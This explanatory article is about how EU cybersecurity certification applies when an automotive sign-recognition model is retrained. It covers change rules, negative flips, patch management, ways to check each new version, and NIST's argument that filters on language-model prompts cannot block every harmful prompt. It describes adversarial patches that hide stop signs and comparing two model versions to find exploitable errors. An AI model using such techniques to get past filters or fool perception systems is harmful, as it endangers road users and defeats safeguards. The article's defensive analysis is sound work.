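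Some developers want to retrain far more often. In *AdaptAV* (2026), a vehicle uploads its live camera stream to the cloud, where a large, highly accurate model guides retraining of the small onboard model. If every car did this separately, a fleet would soon run thousands of different models.

### What the EU scheme requires after certification

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the rules of the EUCC. A certificate holder promises that the products it sells as certified are "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory examined. A certificate lasts at most five years, unless the national authority approves a longer period.

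A supplier that changes the product and wants to keep the certificate must send the certification body an impact analysis report. The report describes each change, identifies the evidence it affects and gives the supplier's conclusion about its effect on assurance. The certification body then decides whether the change is minor or major.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), in force since 29 December 2025, defines a minor change as one that does not adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate, and a major change as one that may. A change whose effects nobody can predict is therefore major. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one, and a single bug fix can count as major because its effects are hard to predict.

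| Event | What the scheme requires |
|---|---|
| Minor change | A maintenance report; the certificate stays as it is |
| Major change | A re-evaluation that reuses earlier results where they still apply |
| New attacks on an unchanged product | A re-assessment by the same laboratory, concentrating on vulnerability analysis |
| Exploitable vulnerability that the supplier can fix | A proposed remedy, which the certification body reviews |
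| Exploitable vulnerability that the supplier cannot fix | Withdrawal of the certificate |

The last rule could be harsh on suppliers of trained models. Suppose researchers publish an adversarial patch that hides stop signs from this camera system and scores 6 points. The supplier has to analyse the report, and a weakness with that score is exploitable at AVA_VAN.2. A programmer can usually repair a missing signature check, but retraining the model may not remove this weakness. If it doesn't, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

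The certification body can also suspend a certificate for up to 42 days while it waits for a remedy, and the national authority can extend the suspension to a year in total. A supplier that kept advertising the retrained system as certified without reporting the change would have at most 30 days to correct this before facing suspension or withdrawal. During a suspension, the supplier must stop promoting the product as certified and tell its customers the reasons, except for details that would create a security risk. The cars can stay on the road because their approval doesn't depend on this certificate.

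### Patches planned in advance

A supplier can prepare for updates during the first evaluation. The Common Criteria's flaw remediation family, ALC_FLR, covers the developer's procedures for handling security flaws. The European Commission also lets the supplier include a patch mechanism in the certification, for three kinds of patch:

- If the patch affects only functions outside the TOE, the supplier installs it and reports it within five working days.
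- If the patch is a minor change defined in advance, the supplier installs it and sends it to the laboratory for review within the same period.
- If the patch fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects on security, the supplier may install it while the laboratory re-evaluates the product.

The snow update fits none of these. The weights are inside the TOE, nobody defined the change in advance, and snow is not an attack. But if the new pictures showed a printed patch that makes cars drive through stop signs, the supplier could update the whole fleet immediately. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) considers this situation, in which researchers publish a new type of attack on a model already in use and its owner wants to defend against it quickly without losing robustness to older attacks. The scheme therefore allows the fastest release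 when the developer has had the least time to test the retrained model.

In November 2023, ISO/IEC (2023) published a general method for patches, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 9569, which adds patch management requirements to the Common Criteria. The laboratory examines the developer's patch procedures during the first evaluation, but the specification includes no tests of the patched product.

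The draft *1st DTS 9569 Patch Management* (ISO/IEC, 2022) sets out a new requirement, ALC_PAM.1, which obliges the developer to document when it releases a patch, how it tests one and how it updates the evaluation evidence. For each patch, the developer writes a security relevance report that lists the flaws, the changes and their effect on security. The draft allows a patch to replace the entire product, so a new weights file should qualify as a patch.

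ISO/IEC wants to help users who have to choose between an evaluated version with a known flaw and a corrected version that nobody has evaluated. Evidence of sound procedures gives them some reason to trust the corrected version. But the security relevance report would be hard to write for a model. A developer of conventional software can name the function that a programmer altered. In the snow update, the developer can report adding 5,000 pictures, but can describe the effect on other signs only as far as it tested them.

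Experience with the method is recent. The programme of the 2026 International Common Criteria Conference in Rome included a talk on using it in practice, by a certifier from Germany's BSI and the head of the laboratory secuvera.

### Why retraining is hard to call minor

A very small model shows how new data can change behaviour far from the new examples. Suppose a sign reader measures how red a sign is (*c*) and how closely its outline matches an octagon (*h*), both from 0 to 1. It reports a stop sign if the score *s* is above 0.5. Before and after retraining on snowy signs, the scores are

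*s*(old) = 0.7*c* + 0.3*h*
*s*(new) = 0.4*c* + 0.6*h*

Snow hides the colour, so training has shifted weight from colour to shape.

| Stop sign | *c* | *h* | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered in snow | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.48 (missed) | 0.66 |
| Clean, in summer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| In summer, with stickers that break up the outline | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.48 (missed) |

The new pictures contained no stickers and no summer scenes, yet the retrained version misses signs with stickers that the old version withstood. An ordinary test with clean signs would not reveal this, because both versions read clean signs correctly.

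A negative flip is an input that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. Average accuracy can hide many of them. Suppose the old version misreads 200 of 10,000 test signs and the new version misreads 150. The new version may have corrected 120 old errors and added 70 new ones. Adding a new type of sign can cause negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that extra classes reduce the margin between neighbouring classes, so a slight shift in the boundary can turn a confident correct answer into a wrong one.

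Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to attacks. They count a robustness negative flip when a strong attack program fails to find an alteration that makes the old model misclassify an image but finds one that works on the new model. The program must design new alterations for each model. The researchers found such flips even when the newer image classifier was more robust on average. Images that lost their robustness were very rarely misclassified without an attack, so repeating the ordinary accuracy tests would have missed nearly all the flips. Their training method, which penalises the new model for losing robustness that the old one had, reduced the flips but did not eliminate them.

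It is hard for a supplier to argue that retraining is a minor change, because the supplier has only test results to show that the model otherwise behaves as before. Under the Commission's definition, a cautious certification body would treat almost every retrained model as a major change. If the supplier retrained monthly and each re-evaluation took two months, the laboratory could examine at most half of the versions.

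### Measured effects of an update

An update can also cause problems outside the updated model. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, studied driving systems in which a perception model turns camera images into a list of numbers and a second trained component, the driving policy, turns those numbers into actions. They replaced the perception model and left the policy unchanged. Two perception models can encode the same street in quite different numbers, even if they differ only in their random starting values for training.

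In the hardest case, the researchers moved from nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings, to the simulator CARLA. They inserted a small repair layer that translates the new model's numbers into those the old policy expects. In its simplest form, the layer calculates

*z*′ = *Az* + *b*

where *z* is the new model's output, and *A* and *b* make *z*′ as close as possible to the old model's output for the same scenes. With a slightly more complex layer, the system kept more than 91% of the driving score it had without the change. Adaptation took 55 minutes instead of 22 hours.

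Switching from real streets to a simulator is a much bigger change than 5,000 pictures of snow, and Li and colleagues measured driving, not resistance to attack. The result still matters to an evaluator, because a new perception model can make the driving worse even if every other component stays the same. An impact analysis that covers only the sign reader's accuracy would miss this. The repair layer is also trained, so adding it is another change that someone has to assess.

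Other experiments show that developers can limit the damage from retraining. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) retrained a detector on a mix of old and new examples. The detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed anomalies and false alarms, rose from 0.52 to about 0.65 on new data and from 0.64 to 0.69 on old data. These are averages, so individual verdicts may still have flipped.

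Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, worked with car images collected at Fujitsu. They updated a model while suppressing new errors in one chosen class, but describe such errors as generally hard to control. A supplier could use such a method to protect stop signs if it knows beforehand which signs matter most.

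### Four ways to check each new version

A supplier that retrains often needs something faster than a full re-evaluation. The four main options would each miss something different:

| Method | What it can catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed test suite, rerun on each version | Old errors and known attacks that work again | Attacks designed for the new version |
| Limits on change, agreed in advance | Large shifts in whatever the limits measure | Harmful changes within the limits |
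| Certification of the training process | Skipped tests and unapproved changes | A bad model from a sound process |
| Monitoring in use | Errors that leave a trace in the fleet's records | Silent errors, and harm before anyone reacts |

A fixed test suite takes little effort to run and makes versions easy to compare. It should store the program that designs the attack patches as well as the finished patches, so that the supplier can run the program against each new model. A supplier can also pass by luck. If it trains 20 independent candidates, all poor, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The supplier should therefore report how many candidates it tested.

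Limits agreed in advance could make regular retraining possible under the EUCC, because retraining within them might count as a predetermined minor change. For example, the certification body could permit updates that cause negative flips on no more than 0.5% of test signs. The supplier would have to compare each version with the one the laboratory evaluated, because if it compared each version only with the previous one, twelve monthly updates could cause negative flips on as many as 6% of the signs.

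*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) proposes a stricter kind of limit, a region of weights within which the model is guaranteed to keep a stated property. The supplier could then retrain inside the region without checking that property again. It is difficult to make the region large enough to allow useful updates. The guarantee also covers only the stated property, and nobody can yet state "recognises stop signs under any patch" in a form that a program can prove.

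Certifying the training process is close to what ISO/IEC TS 9569 offers, and it would depend on the kind of control over training data that ISO/IEC 26160 may require. It would expose a supplier that released the snow update without testing it. But the sign reader in the small example could come from a flawless process, with correct labels, complete records and no unauthorised access.

Monitoring works well for common errors. Suppose each of the 10,000 cars passes ten mapped stop signs a day and normally misses 1% of them. The supplier would see about 1,000 misses a day. If an update raised the rate to 1.5%, the extra 500 would stand out within a day. Twenty misses caused by a patch on one sign would not be noticeable in the total, but would be obvious if the supplier sorted the misses by location. The cars would already have passed the sign by then, and if they missed a temporary sign that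 was not on the map, there would be no record of it at all.

A supplier could combine these methods by rerunning the suite, spending a fixed number of days on new attacks against the new weights, checking the flips against the agreed limit, and then sending the update to a few hundred cars before the rest. The new attacks matter most for security because they are the only step meant to find weaknesses that appeared with the update.

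### NIST's argument for constant updates

In a news release of 9 June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, argues against treating AI security as a one-time task. The argument relies on a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) considers systems that are based on language models and used through written prompts. The operator has a finite policy that blocks unacceptable prompts. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it.

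The argument adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. Choose a large number *n* and consider this statement about a blocked prompt *x*: every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.
2. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because anyone can lengthen one with harmless words. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many prompts.
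3. Now write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first *x* for which the checker confirms the statement.
4. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. For *n* = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
5. If the program ever produced an *x*, a short program would have output a prompt that supposedly only long programs can output. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement, although it is often true.

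A second theorem adapts the argument to prompts of limited length, as in real systems.

Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow from these steps alone. The statement the checker cannot confirm is about the length of programs, and the policy already blocks the prompts in question. A filter that refused every prompt would let nothing harmful through, though it would be useless. For filters that people would use, the ambiguity of language and the long record of successful attacks, both of which Vassilev also describes, are stronger evidence for the conclusion.

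The proof has little bearing on a narrow perception model. Vassilev extends the result to every architecture because all of them compute, but the theorems concern systems that must prevent people from using prompts to extract undesirable information. A sign reader has no such information to protect, and its failures are wrong labels. The theorems also don't show that a working patch exists for every sign reader. They are more relevant to the experimental driving models that follow written instructions on signs, because the attacker's input to those models is language.

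NIST recommends red teams that search constantly for new attacks, continuous updates, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly. It aims to make finding an attack take more resources than attackers have, which is close to the idea behind attack potential. This advice also suits a sign reader, because published attacks keep improving. But retraining a sign reader can undo an earlier defence, whereas an operator can usually add a rule to a filter without changing the others. Each update would need new attack tests, and the supplier would have to check again whether the certificate still applies.

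### What an update tells an attacker

Frequent updates also give attackers more to study. Two officials of Italy's cybersecurity agency warn in the abstract of their ICCC talk, *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026), that patching has become less effective. They say attackers can use AI to compare the vulnerable version of a program with the patched one within minutes and discover new vulnerabilities. The abstract gives no measurements.

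Two files of weights are harder to compare directly, since nearly every number differs. But an attacker who has both can run them on the same pictures and collect those where their outputs differ. Pictures that only the new version classifies correctly reveal errors in the old one, which still runs in every car without the update. If 20% of the remaining cars install the update each day, about half the fleet is still vulnerable after three days (0.8³ ≈ 51%). The attacker can also use negative flips, the pictures that only the old version classifies correctly, as a starting point for attacking the new version. The supplier should make the same comparison before release.

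### How buyers read a certificate

Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University, whose laboratory develops the sec-certs database, told Zorz (2026) in the interview *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* that many buyers take a Common Criteria certificate to mean that a product has no vulnerabilities. The certificate covers only the vendor's own claims about one version and configuration. Bakhtina would expect a purchasing manager to look first for the exact version, the assurance level, the evaluated configuration and what is out of scope. A manager who doesn't know the scheme may need more than an hour for this.

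In a 2024 analysis by Bakhtina's team, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities matched to certified products, excluding smart cards, became public after the certification date. Many of these flaws may have been present but undiscovered during the evaluation. The other four in ten were already public by the certification date, so if the matches are correct, a laboratory could have found them by searching public sources.

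Retraining a model makes these mistakes easier to make. Under the EUCC, ENISA's website must show whether a certificate is in force and which versions it covers. But since December 2025, a minor change has led to a maintenance report instead of a new certificate. To check whether the certificate covers the sign reader in a particular car, a buyer has to find the version number of the reader's weights and look for it in those reports.
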